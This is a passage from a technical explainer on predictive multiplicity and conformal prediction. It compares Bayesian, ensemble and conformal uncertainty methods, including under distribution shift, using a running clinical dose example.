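If the doctor uses the wrong reading, patients with unequal readings will have very large scores. But exchangeability limits how often this can happen when no earlier record has unequal readings. If the doctor has thirty-nine records, the probability that only the fortieth patient has unequal readings is at most 1/40, because each of the forty is equally likely to be the exception. The intervals can miss every such patient without reducing average coverage below its target. If unequal readings are common, the calibration errors will widen everyone's interval instead.

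### Experiments that changed only the random seed

In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues showed that underspecification was common in the neural networks of the time. They trained the same network several times, changing little more than the random seed, and checked that the copies did equally well on ordinary held-out data. Then they compared the copies on stress tests, which measure performance on altered data, data from unfamiliar equipment, or data from particular groups of people.

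For photographs, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, accuracy averaged 19.7%, and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. They also made 30 versions of a larger network from one pretrained model. These averaged 86.2% on ordinary images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, and 46.2% on images with strongly altered contrast, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Accuracy on ordinary images was at most weakly related to accuracy on corrupted ones.

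The differences were larger for individual images. D'Amour and colleagues also used ObjectNet, a collection of images showing familiar objects in unusual positions and surroundings. On average, two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on the labels of 24.5% of ordinary images of the same kinds of object and 50.9% of ObjectNet images. Yet the copies' overall accuracy on ObjectNet varied by only about 0.2 points. Two models can therefore have almost the same accuracy on a stress test and still disagree on about half of the images.

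The medical results supported the same conclusion, but more weakly. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease differed only in the random start of their final training stage. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. This difference was unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007), although only 287 images came from the new camera type. Two of the copies were about equally well calibrated on the four familiar camera types, but their calibration clearly differed on the new one.

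Ten copies of a network that classifies skin conditions varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall. The variation was hard to explain by chance for only one of the four types tested (p = 0.03), and D'Amour and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory.

D'Amour and colleagues give a realistic version of the two equal readings, taken from genetics. Many genetic variants almost always occur together, so analysts group them and put one variant from each group into the model. They built 1,000 models of eye pressure that differed in which variants they used. All did about equally well on British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study, but their performance varied much more on participants whom the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the models' performance on the two sets of participants was only 0.135.

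D'Amour and colleagues also give an example from epidemiology in which the model family is exactly right. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. The first weeks of data determine this difference but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.3 per day with D = 5 days and β = 0.15 with D = 20 both give growth of 0.1 per day, but the standard equations predict that about 6% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and 30% in the second. In their simulations, the starting value of D determined which forecast the training procedure returned, and the distribution of starting values strongly affected the distribution of forecasts. The spread among those forecasts is therefore no more objective than the 2.8 in the readings example.

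D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that retraining with new seeds explores only part of the set of good models. Teney and colleagues found that different starting values don't always produce substantially different models, so they added a training penalty that forces the models to use different features. They obtained three models that gave the same answer to one question about a photograph but relied on different parts of it.

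### Recent research on predictive multiplicity

Since 2025, several researchers have measured how much equally good models disagree about individual people. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, retrained each of several models 100 times and recorded the middle 95% of each person's risk estimates. Trained on 500 simulated patients, logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers were both about 73% accurate. For people with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5, the estimates from different training samples spanned 0.26 on average with logistic regression and 0.49 with the network. With 5,000 patients, the spans fell to 0.08 and 0.15.

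When Miller and Blume kept the 500 patients fixed and changed only the seed, the network's estimates spanned 0.14. They call this comparable to the effect of drawing new patients, but it is little more than a quarter of the 0.49 span that new patients produced. Estimates can also vary between seeds when the data fully determine the model. Their logistic regression has a single best solution, and a deterministic fitting procedure found it every time. With a randomised procedure, the estimates spanned 0.08, presumably because the runs stopped at slightly different distances from the solution.

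A wide span of estimates matters most when it crosses a decision threshold. Miller and Blume also used records of heart-attack patients, about 7% of whom died within 30 days, with a decision threshold near that rate. The networks disagreed most about high-risk patients, for whom nearly all the estimates were above the threshold. The disagreement made the estimates less trustworthy but often left the treatment decision unchanged.

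Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, explain why equally accurate models can treat people differently. As long as a model makes mistakes, another model can make the same number of mistakes about other people. Two yes-or-no classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can disagree about up to 20% of people, and this limit falls as accuracy rises.

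This helps explain two findings that seem to conflict. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical models, reports that larger models disagree less when the extra capacity improves accuracy. In Miller and Blume's tests, the more flexible model was no more accurate, and its predictions were less stable.

Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report accuracy for specific people as well as for whole datasets. They propose reporting how much equally accurate models disagree about each person, which requires only retraining the model. Disagreement is a sensible warning sign, because it gives the person good reason to question the decision. A lack of disagreement proves much less, since the models that started from zero in the readings example would have shown none.

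The same problem affects attempts to remove the disagreement. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes ways to make good models more consistent, some of which give up a little accuracy. Consistency may be valuable in itself, for instance when one model would grant a loan and another would refuse it. But making all the models predict 6 for the patient with readings of 10 and 2 would not be evidence that 6 is right.

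*Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) shows that when models forecast several days at once, comparing them one day at a time can also miss part of their disagreement. Suppose one model predicts one hospital admission on Monday and another predicts three, and the two predictions for Tuesday are also one and three. If the same model gives the higher number on both days, one model predicts a total of two admissions and the other predicts six. If a different model gives the higher number each day, both predict a total of four, but one predicts a rise and the other a fall. The range on each day is one to three in both cases.

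### Different conformal intervals for the same person

Equally good models can give one person different conformal intervals. In the readings example, the three intervals don't overlap. The dose example shows a milder effect. Suppose two clinics each recruit their own twenty training patients and fit lines with similar held-out errors and a similar margin. In half of such comparisons, the centres of the two intervals for patient B would differ by more than about 4.4 mmHg, compared with 0.9 for patient A. When the outcome is a category, the prediction sets can differ less than the models' top choices, because two classifiers that rank different diagnoses first may both include the two diagnoses in their sets.

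Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Model Multiplicity Affect Prediction Intervals?*, describe conformal prediction as "blind" to the choice among good models and ask when this matters. For a type of linear regression with normally distributed features, they prove that there is a critical tolerance proportional to σ²/p, where σ² is the noise variance and p is the number of features. Intervals that allow for all the good models are about as wide as ordinary conformal intervals below this tolerance, but above it disagreement among those models accounts for most of the width.

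The form of this threshold follows from a rough calculation. If a model has p weights to estimate and its expected squared error is ε above the minimum, its prediction can typically differ from the best model's by about √(εp). This difference equals the noise standard deviation, σ, when ε is σ²/p.

On six standard datasets, the usual tolerances were all below the critical value, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that multiplicity cannot be seen in the intervals for typical regression on tabular data. This is good evidence about the typical patient but not about an unusual one. In the dose example, σ²/p is 8, counting both the intercept and the slope, so the earlier tolerance of 0.8 is far below it. For a typical patient, the good lines differ from the best one by at most about 1.3 mmHg, much less than the noise standard deviation of 4 mmHg. But for patient B, they differ from it by up to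 4.6 mmHg.

The closest real-world evidence is about groups, not individuals. Broden, Simson and Kern (2026), in *Conformal Prediction and the Many-Worlds of Fairness*, used German administrative records to predict long-term unemployment. They created 900 versions of the modelling process and calibrated each separately. The modelling choices affected the average size of prediction sets for groups defined by gender and nationality, and smaller sets did not always go with better coverage for a group. Group averages can't show how often the same jobseeker would receive a different set, and none of this research measures that directly.

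A person's interval can change even if the model stays the same. *Replicable Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that two independent calibration sets almost never give the same threshold when the scores are continuous, and warns that someone could exploit this by recalibrating repeatedly and keeping the most favourable result. Suppose the manufacturer of the clinic's prediction software draws twenty different calibration sets of nineteen patients and uses the one that gives the narrowest margin. By the Beta formula given earlier, actual coverage would typically be about 75% instead of 90%. This variation comes from the small calibration set, so it would occur even if the data had ruled out every model but one.

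### A score that includes the disagreement

A defender of conformal prediction can reply that the analyst is free to choose the score, and that a suitable score could include the disagreement. For example, the doctor could train an ensemble, let m(x) be its average prediction and v(x) the variance among its members, and use

s(x, y) = |y − m(x)| / √(σ² + v(x))

where σ is the noise standard deviation. Patients about whom the models disagree then get wider intervals, and average coverage is still guaranteed.

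In the readings example, this works if the ensemble is suitable. The models agree about every calibration patient, so a patient with equal readings still gets a margin of 1. For the patient with readings of 10 and 2, an ensemble with a spread of 2.8 gives an interval of about [1.2, 10.8], which describes what the doctor knows much better than [9, 11] does. So the reply is correct about what a conformal interval can express.

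But the extra width comes entirely from the ensemble. If the starting values varied a tenth as much, the spread would be 0.28 and the interval would be about [4.9, 7.1]. If every run started at zero, the interval would be [5, 7]. All three ensembles have the same calibration scores, because v(x) is zero for every calibration patient. So calibration can't show which interval is right, and the coverage guarantee applies equally to all three.

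Once the two quantities are combined, they also can't be separated. A score of 1.5 could come from an error of 0.9 for a patient on whom all the models agree, or an error of 4.3 for one on whom they disagree widely. Similarly, Chau and colleagues had previously described their summaries of conformal p-values as measuring epistemic uncertainty, but in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* they call the quantity "total conformal uncertainty" and state that it does not separate the aleatoric and epistemic parts. In a controlled experiment, one of their summaries stayed above zero when the labels were noisy, even with a perfect model and unlimited calibration data. It fell to zero only when the features completely determined the label.

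To tell whether the data leave this patient's prediction undetermined, a doctor therefore has to look at v(x) itself and at how the ensemble's members came to differ.

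## What happens to each method when new cases differ from old ones

Patient B takes an unusual dose, but she may still belong to the population that supplied the doctor's records. Distribution shift is a different problem, which arises when the doctor uses the fitted line at a second clinic whose patients differ as a group from the first clinic's. Its mildest form is covariate shift, in which the distribution of features changes but patients with the same features respond as before. An example is a second clinic that differs only in prescribing higher doses. The shift is more serious if patients with the same features respond differently, for instance because the second clinic treats people for whom other drugs have already failed.

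Conformal prediction fails here because its proof assumes the new patient's error is equally likely to have any rank among the twenty, which is not true if errors tend to be larger at the second clinic. If half the second clinic's patients took dose 5 and half dose 15, the ±6.9 mmHg margin would contain the outcome for 91% of one half and 74% of the other, or about 83% overall. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives a real example, using US counties in the Eastern time zone to predict how the Democratic vote changed between 2016 and 2020 in the other counties. Ordinary conformal intervals with a 90% target contained the outcome in only 74.3% of those other counties.

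If the linear model is true, the Bayesian interval stays correct when the mix of doses changes, because ±10.0 mmHg is right at dose 15 however many patients take it. But the posterior comes from records at lower doses, so the model is untested at dose 15. If the effect levels off, the Bayesian interval and an ensemble of lines are both wrong at that dose, and the error affects more patients at the second clinic because more of them take it.

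### Weighting the calibration cases

If only the features have changed, the doctor can give more weight to calibration patients who resemble those at the second clinic. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, base the weights on the likelihood ratio

w(x) = frequency of x in the new population / frequency of x in the old one

with densities in place of frequencies for continuous features. Suppose a fifth of the first clinic's patients take doses above 7, compared with three fifths of the second clinic's. The ratio is then 0.6/0.2 = 3 for high doses and 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for the others.

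To see how the weights repair the rank argument, imagine the twenty records in a pile, with no indication of which belongs to the new patient. Under exchangeability, each has a probability of 1/20. Under covariate shift, the probability is proportional to w(x), so a high-dose record is six times as likely as a low-dose one to be the new patient's. Each record therefore gets the weight

w(xᵢ) / (sum of w over all twenty records)

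The new patient's error is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. The margin is the smallest calibration error such that errors of that size or smaller carry at least 90% of the total weight.

Suppose fifteen of the nineteen calibration patients took low doses and four took high ones. For a new patient on dose 5, each low-dose record has a weight of 2.5% and each high-dose record 15%. If the largest error, 8.4 mmHg, belongs to a high-dose patient, the doctor can't leave it out, and the margin grows from ±6.9 to ±8.4 mmHg. For a new patient on dose 9, her own record has a weight of 13%. The nineteen calibration errors have a combined weight of only 87%, which is below the required coverage, so her interval is infinite.

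The interval is infinite whenever the new patient's own weight exceeds α. If one patient in a thousand at the first clinic takes a dose above 12, as Patient B does, compared with one in ten at the second, her ratio is 100. None of the nineteen calibration patients took such a dose, so her own weight is about 85%, far above α. For a finite interval, the other ratios must add up to at least nine times hers, or 900. The ratio averages 1 over the old population, so this would take about 900 calibration patients. The infinite interval at least shows that there are too few similar patients, which can't be seen from an interval of ±6.9.

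Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, with a 90% target. They resampled the test data so that some conditions became more common. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary intervals covered 90.2% of the original test cases but 82.2% of the shifted ones. Weighting with the true ratio raised coverage of the shifted cases to 90.8%. In practice nobody knows the ratio, so they also estimated it by training a classifier to distinguish old cases from new ones by their features. If the classifier gives a case a probability p of being new, then p/(1 − p) is proportional to the ratio. Weighting with these estimates gave 91.0% coverage.

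Coverage also varied more between splits, because weighting reduces the effective size of the calibration set. A common rule of thumb for that size is (Σw)²/Σw², which gives 9.6 for the nineteen patients above. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) calls weighted conformal prediction the standard tool for covariate shift, but shows how pessimistic some guarantees for a single calibration set can be. In its example, the ratio is 21 for one small group and about 0.99 for everyone else. A bound based on the largest ratio then treats the calibration set as if it were 21 times smaller, even though the group makes up less than 0.1% of the old population.

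The weighted guarantee holds only if the ratio is correct, and the ratio is hard to estimate when there are many features. It is easier if the doctor knows what caused the shift. For example, if the clinics differ only in their proportions of men and women, those proportions are enough. The guarantee also requires that patients with the same features respond alike in both clinics, which nobody can check without outcomes from the second clinic. If that clinic reserves dose 15 for people who did not respond to lower doses, weighting by dose corrects for how many patients take it but not for how they respond.

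### Limiting the loss of coverage

Barber and colleagues take a different approach in their 2022 paper. They choose the weights in advance, without looking at the data, and ask how much coverage is lost if the cases are not exchangeable. Each calibration case gets a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and the new case gets 1. Dividing by the total gives the normalised weights vᵢ, and then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ vᵢ dᵢ

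Here dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole data sequence changes if case i and the new case trade places. It is the total variation distance between the original and swapped distributions, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event. For independent cases, dᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of case i and the new case.

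In a clinic whose population drifts slowly, the distributions of two patients might differ by at most 0.0001 for each place between them in the sequence. The doctor might give the latest calibration patient a weight of 0.99, the one before 0.99², and so on. The loss of coverage is then at most 2 × 0.0001/(1 − 0.99), or 2 percentage points, so a 90% interval has at least 88% coverage. After a sudden change k patients ago, the loss is at most 0.99ᵏ, which is 37 points for k = 100 and 5 points for k = 300. Weights that fade faster would adapt sooner but leave fewer useful cases. With a factor below 0.9, the new patient's own weight exceeds 10% and every 90% interval is infinite.

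The bound holds for any data, but the doctor usually can't calculate it. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that estimating total variation distance is impractical without knowing the densities, and proposes other ways to estimate the loss of coverage from unlabelled data. Barber and colleagues think qualitative knowledge is often enough, such as knowing that recent patients are more like the next one. They acknowledge that if the new case comes from a distribution unlike anything in the data, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions. Unlike weights from an estimated likelihood ratio, fixed weights are sure to keep the full coverage guarantee if the data turn out to be exchangeable.

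They tested the fixed weights on 3,444 Australian electricity records from 1996 to 1999, predicting how much power passed between two states. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% of outcomes, and the weighted version covered 89.0% with intervals about 7% wider. When they also gave recent records more weight in fitting the model, coverage was 89.3% and the intervals were about 7% narrower than the ordinary ones, so updating the model was at least as useful as correcting the margin.

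### Adjusting the target after each outcome

A clinic that learns each patient's outcome before treating the next can correct its intervals as it goes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed α with a value that changes after every case:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − error(t))

The error is 1 if the last interval missed the outcome and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α(t) by 0.0045, which tends to widen the next interval. A hit raises α(t) by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

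If α(t) falls below 0, the prediction set contains every outcome, so the next case is a hit and α(t) rises. If α(t) exceeds 1, the set is empty, so the next case is a miss and α(t) falls. It can therefore never leave the range from −γ to 1 + γ. Its total movement over T cases is γT times the difference between α and the actual miss rate, so that difference has to shrink as T grows:

|miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γT)

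The bound requires no assumption about the data, and holds even if an opponent chooses them to defeat the method. But convergence can be slow. With α(1) = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound is 18 percentage points after 1,000 patients and 1.8 after 10,000.

Gibbs and Candès applied the rule to the volatility of twelve stocks. They show results for four where ordinary conformal prediction clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. With the rule, coverage over any two-year period stayed about as close to 90% as it would in independent trials with a 90% success rate. A larger step size γ makes the rule adapt faster but also makes the intervals swing between too wide and too narrow. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) lists several later methods that address the choice of step size.

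The guarantee still applies only to the average over time. The all-or-nothing rule described earlier would also satisfy it, and the long-run average could be correct even if the intervals missed every patient on dose 15. The method also needs outcomes soon after each prediction, so it suits stock prices better than a disease that takes ten years to develop.

### Calibrating on whole hospitals

A doctor with data from many hospitals can treat each hospital as one unit. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the hospitals are exchangeable, even if patients from different hospitals are not. In its split method, the doctor fits a model on some of the hospitals and then, for each remaining hospital, finds the margin needed to cover 90% of its patients. With nineteen calibration hospitals, the 18th smallest of these margins has at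 least a 90% chance of covering at least 90% of the patients at the next hospital.

This is a stronger guarantee than average coverage, but it requires many hospitals, no matter how many patients each one has. With only eight hospitals, the margin would be infinite. Duchi and colleagues found that their intervals can be too wide, and proposed a way to shrink them using limited information from the new hospital. The assumption would also fail if the new hospital were a specialist centre and all the others were general hospitals.

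### Bayesian networks and ensembles on altered data

Bayesian and ensemble methods have no comparable guarantee under shift, so the evidence for them comes mostly from experiments. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early large comparison in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained networks on images, text and advertising records, then tested them on altered data. They distorted the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs in 16 ways, each at five strengths. The methods included Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference, ensembles of ten networks, and temperature scaling, which adjusts one network's confidence using held-out data.

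Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the distortions grew stronger. Ensembles did best on most measures, and five members gave most of the benefit. Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary images, but under strong distortion it was much worse calibrated than the ensembles. On the advertising data, it gave worse probabilities under shift than no adjustment. Like ordinary conformal prediction, it relies on held-out cases from the old population, so good results on those cases are weak evidence of how it will perform on a new population.

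More accurate Bayesian inference did not solve the problem. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on CIFAR-10. On ordinary images, the Bayesian average was over 5 percentage points more accurate than a single network with the most probable weights. On the most heavily pixelated images, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for the single network.

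Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, explain why noise in new images can affect a Bayesian neural network more than a single network. In a standard collection of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, with a value of zero, so the weights that multiply them have no effect on the network's predictions. The data therefore contain no information about those weights, and their posterior is the same as their prior. If noise makes a corner pixel grey in a new image, the Bayesian network multiplies that pixel by random weights drawn from the prior. The single network ignores the noise because ordinary training penalises large weights, which pushes the unused ones towards zero.

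In linear regression, the random weights cancel out in the average, so the average prediction is the same as the single model's and only the interval widens. In a neural network, their effects don't cancel, because a typical unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If the weight on a corner pixel is equally likely to be 1 or −1 and the pixel's value becomes 1, a unit with no other input outputs 1 or 0, and the average is 0.5. With a weight of zero, the output would be 0. The averaged network therefore responds to a pixel that carries no information about the digit.

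Izmailov and colleagues show that the same thing happens whenever the training features have an exact linear relationship, as the two equal blood readings did. They address this with a prior that keeps weights small in directions in which the training data do not vary. This prior made the Bayesian networks roughly as robust as ensembles, but it relies on the assumption that new variation in those directions is irrelevant. That assumption is sensible for noise in the corner of an image, but for the patient with readings of 10 and 2 it would hide the uncertainty about which reading to trust.

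Ensemble members also come from ordinary training, so they all tend to ignore a pixel that never varied in the training data. This makes their predictions more robust, but it also removes disagreement that could have warned the user. The 44% and 69% figures measure accuracy, so they don't show which method's uncertainty is more useful. Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, argues that even Bayesian networks and ensembles are hard to compare systematically, because researchers measure uncertainty by mutual information in one and variance in the other. Conformal prediction produces a third kind of output, a prediction set.

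### Guarantees and warnings

The methods differ in what they need from the new population and what they guarantee there:

| Method | Needs from the new population | Guarantee | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal | Nothing | Average coverage | Old and new cases are exchangeable |
| Likelihood-ratio weights | Features, but no outcomes | Average coverage in the new population | The ratio is right and the response to given features is unchanged |
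| Fixed weights | Nothing | Average coverage minus a loss, usually of unknown size | For a small loss, heavily weighted cases resemble the new one |
| Online rule | The outcome of each case | Long-run share of hits | None about the data |
| Several hospitals | Nothing | A high chance of good coverage at the next hospital | Hospitals are exchangeable |
| Bayesian inference | Nothing | Stated probability for these features | The model and prior are right there |
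| Ensemble | Nothing | None | For a useful spread, members differ where data are lacking |

The doctor can get a warning about patient B from three of these methods before her outcome is known. At dose 15, the Bayesian interval and the ensemble spread are larger than at dose 5, and the likelihood-ratio interval is infinite. The ordinary conformal margin with the absolute error is the same at both doses. When the outcome is a category, the highest p-value of any label can also serve as a warning, because it is low when no label would make the case look typical. Chau and colleagues call this value conformal credibility.

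The classifier behind the likelihood ratio can detect any change in the features, including harmless ones such as a new way of recording weight. The Bayesian interval and the ensemble spread respond only to changes that affect the predictions of the models under consideration, so they raise fewer false alarms but miss errors that all the models share.

No warning based on features alone can detect a change in the response. Suppose the second clinic unknowingly uses tablets with half the stated amount of the drug. A patient on a nominal dose of 5 has the same recorded features as patient A, so every method gives her the same interval or spread. With a true slope of 2 mmHg per unit, her average fall is 7 mmHg instead of 12, and both the conformal and the Bayesian interval contain the outcome for only about two thirds of such patients. Of the first twenty outcomes, six or seven would probably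 fall outside their intervals, instead of the expected two. By then the online rule with γ = 0.005 would have lowered α(t) only from 0.10 to about 0.08, so the doctor would do better to count the misses and investigate than to rely on the rule.

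## Putting a conformal guarantee on Bayesian and ensemble predictions

Split conformal prediction with the absolute error gives patients A and B the same margin. The Bayesian calculation gives B a wider one, but it can be wrong for everybody if its assumptions are false. Several research groups therefore combine the two. A Bayesian model or an ensemble determines the relative widths of the patients' intervals, and conformal calibration then sets their overall size.

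In the dose example, the doctor divides each calibration patient's error by the Bayesian predictive standard deviation at that patient's dose. This deviation is 4.1 mmHg at dose 5 and 6.1 mmHg at dose 15. If the 18th smallest of the 19 ratios is 1.7, that becomes the multiplier, and the intervals are ±7.0 mmHg for A and ±10.3 mmHg for B. If the relation is linear and the noise is normal, both intervals contain about 91% of outcomes. The Bayesian calculation alone used a multiplier of 1.645, so calibration changes little when the model is right.

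It changes much more when the model is wrong in a simple way. In the earlier case where the noise was 6 instead of the assumed 4, Bayesian coverage fell to about 73%. Calibration raises the multiplier to about 2.55, which brings coverage back to 91% at both doses. Calibration corrects any mistake that makes the standard deviations wrong by the same factor for every patient.

### Why the scale must include noise

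Dividing by the ensemble spread alone works badly. The bootstrapped lines have a spread of 0.9 mmHg at dose 5 and 4.6 at dose 15. Most of the error in a patient's prediction is noise, which the spread leaves out, so the multiplier has to be large. With a multiplier of 6, the intervals are about ±5 for A and ±27 for B. They contain the outcome for about 81% of patients like A and nearly all patients like B.

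Brodeur, Charest and Archambault (2026) applied this approach to radiotherapy in *A First Application of Split Conformal Prediction for Dose Prediction*. They trained sixteen networks to predict the radiation dose, in grays (Gy), throughout the body of a patient with head-and-neck cancer. They divided the error at each voxel, a small cube of the scan, by the spread of the networks' predictions there. Voxels from one patient are not exchangeable with those of another, so the researchers calibrated on one summary score per patient. They randomly split 100 patients not used to train the networks into 50 for calibration and 50 for testing, and repeated the split 25 times.

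Using the 90th percentile of each patient's voxel scores as the summary guaranteed that at least 90% of patients would have at least 90% of their voxels inside the intervals. Dividing by the spread reduced the median interval width from 17.9 to 8.6 Gy in target regions and from 17.7 to 12.2 Gy in tissue that was neither a target nor an organ at risk. But calibrating each type of region separately, without dividing by the spread, also reduced the width in target regions to 8.6 Gy.

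When the summary was the largest voxel score, the intervals had to cover every voxel at once. Using the spread then increased the median width in the organs at risk from 56 to 80 Gy, the whole range the researchers allowed. This is probably because a single voxel where all sixteen networks agree on a wrong value produces a very large ratio of error to spread, which widens every interval. Coverage was close to 90% with both summaries, with or without the spread.

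One advantage of using an ensemble's spread alone is that calibration cancels out its arbitrary scale, which in Young's linear models depends on the starting values. Once the doctor adds the noise variance, the scale no longer cancels, because one multiplier can't correct the noise and the spread separately. If the spread were half its correct size, B's interval would be only about ±8 and would cover about four in five patients like her.

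### The posterior density as the score

A Bayesian can also use the posterior predictive density as the score. The prediction set then contains every outcome whose density is above a calibrated cut-off. According to Deliu and Liseo, Larry Wasserman proposed an equivalent method in 2011. The set can have several separate pieces. In *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via Decision-Theoretic Threshold Selection* (2026), Wu, Lohmanova and colleagues simulated outcomes clustered around two values. Leaving out the gap between the clusters reduced the average set size from 4.82 to 2.07.

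*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends this score as a way to use prior information without relying on it for coverage. Peter Hoff proved in 2023 that, under certain conditions, full conformal prediction with a version of this score has the smallest expected set size, averaged over the prior, of all methods with at least the same coverage.

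The method with the smallest average set size may not suit patient B. Her predictive distribution is wide, so its density is low everywhere, and fewer outcomes pass a cut-off that is the same for everyone. With a cut-off that gives ±7.1 mmHg to a typical patient, two units from the average dose, A gets ±7.0 and B gets ±8.9. Coverage at dose 15 is then about 86%, compared with 91% when the doctor divides errors by the predictive deviation. The method reduces width where extra coverage would need the most additional width. For a patient whose predictive deviation exceeded about 18 mmHg, the set would be empty.

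Full conformal prediction normally requires a new posterior for every candidate outcome. *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021), by Edwin Fong and Chris Holmes, avoids this by reusing one set of draws from the original posterior. For each candidate y, the method weights each draw θ by f(y | x, θ), the model's probability density for y, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. The weighted draws approximate the posterior after adding the candidate to the data. Fong and Holmes also extend the method to hierarchical models, in which groups such as hospitals have their own parameters but share information.

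Deliu and Liseo compared ordinary and conformal Bayesian intervals in simulations with twenty counts, each the number of successes in twenty trials with a success probability of 0.7. With a neutral prior, conformal calibration had no clear advantage. With strong priors that conflicted with the data, the ordinary intervals' coverage fell below the 90% target, while the conformal intervals' coverage stayed above it but the intervals became wider.

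Wu and colleagues found a larger difference in records of 442 diabetes patients, with an 80% target. Ordinary credible intervals covered 78.5% of outcomes under a reasonable prior but 49.2% under one that put the noise close to zero. Fong and Holmes's method covered 79.2% under both. The second prior makes credible intervals too narrow for every patient, which is the kind of mistake calibration corrects best. Using the posterior hardly narrowed the conformal intervals, whose average width was 1.80, compared with 1.81 for ordinary split conformal prediction. Its main benefit was that the width varied less between random splits of the data.

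In a second test, on breast cancer diagnosis, the credible sets covered 98.9% of cases. Wu and colleagues count this as a failure because the target was 80%. The conformal Bayesian sets covered 80.3%, but they contained 0.81 labels on average, so at least 19% of patients got an empty set. A doctor would surely prefer the credible sets, which averaged 1.05 labels.

### Calibrating an ensemble without a separate calibration set

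The jackknife+-after-bootstrap, which Byol Kim, Chen Xu and Rina Foygel Barber introduced in 2020, uses the models in a bootstrap ensemble to measure errors on patients left out of training. If the doctor resamples all thirty-nine patients, each sample leaves out about fourteen of them, so for every patient there are some models trained without that patient's record. The error for each patient is the difference between the average prediction of those models and the patient's actual outcome. The interval for a new patient combines these thirty-nine errors with the thirty-nine averaged predictions that the same groups of models make for the new patient.

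The doctor gets a calibrated ensemble with little more computation than it takes to train one, and doesn't have to set any patients aside. The guarantee is weaker, at 1 − 2α, or 80% for a 90% target, although coverage is usually close to the target. The method also does little for B, because each averaged prediction leaves out only one patient. Even at dose 15, these predictions would typically differ by only about half a mmHg, far less than the bootstrap spread.

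### Adding the ensemble's disagreement to the score

Conformalized quantile regression moves both edges of the estimated band by the same amount for every patient. In 2024, Raphael Rossellini, Barber and Rebecca Willett proposed moving each edge in proportion to how much an ensemble's estimates of that edge vary. Another version uses the ensemble members' ranked estimates. The average coverage guarantee still holds because the calibration step is unchanged.

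Later researchers have used both versions as baselines, with mixed results. They scored each interval by its width, plus a penalty if the outcome fell outside it. For a 90% target, the penalty is twenty times the distance between the outcome and the interval. In *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores*, the first version had a better average score than ordinary conformalized quantile regression on nine of thirteen datasets, and the second was worse on all thirteen. In a 2026 comparison, the first version was better on only four of twelve datasets.

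*Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* presents its own method, EPICSCORE, which can be added to any score. The analyst divides the calibration data in two and uses one half to fit a Bayesian model of how large the scores tend to be for cases with given features. The new score is

s′(x, y) = F( s(x, y) | x, D )

where D is that half of the calibration data and F is the predicted probability that a score at x is no larger than the one observed. In other words, it is the old score's predicted percentile among similar cases. The other half of the data sets the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.92, patient B's margin is the 92nd percentile of the errors the model predicts at dose 15. That percentile should be large if the model recognises that it has seen few such doses.

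EPICSCORE guarantees average coverage with any Bayesian model. Conditional coverage also approaches the target if the predicted distribution of scores converges to the true one as the data grow. Across fifty random splits of each of the thirteen datasets, the best version of EPICSCORE had the best score, or statistically tied for it, on twelve, both for quantile regression and for ordinary point predictions. In a test on photographs with an 80% target, prediction sets were grouped by size, and the lowest coverage in any group was 73% with EPICSCORE and 55% with the ordinary cumulative score.

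### Separate multipliers for noise and disagreement

*CLEAR* tackles the problem that one multiplier can't correct two scales. Its interval is

prediction ± ( γ₁ × noise margin + γ₂ × ensemble margin )

The ensemble margin comes from models fitted to bootstrap samples, and the noise margin comes from quantile regression on the ensemble's prediction errors. For each of more than 4,000 values of the ratio γ₂/γ₁, the software finds the γ₁ that gives the target coverage on held-out data. It then keeps the ratio whose intervals have the lowest quantile loss, which penalises both width and misses. The experiments used the same held-out cases for calibration and for choosing the ratio, so the standard coverage proof does not apply exactly, but coverage stayed close to the target.

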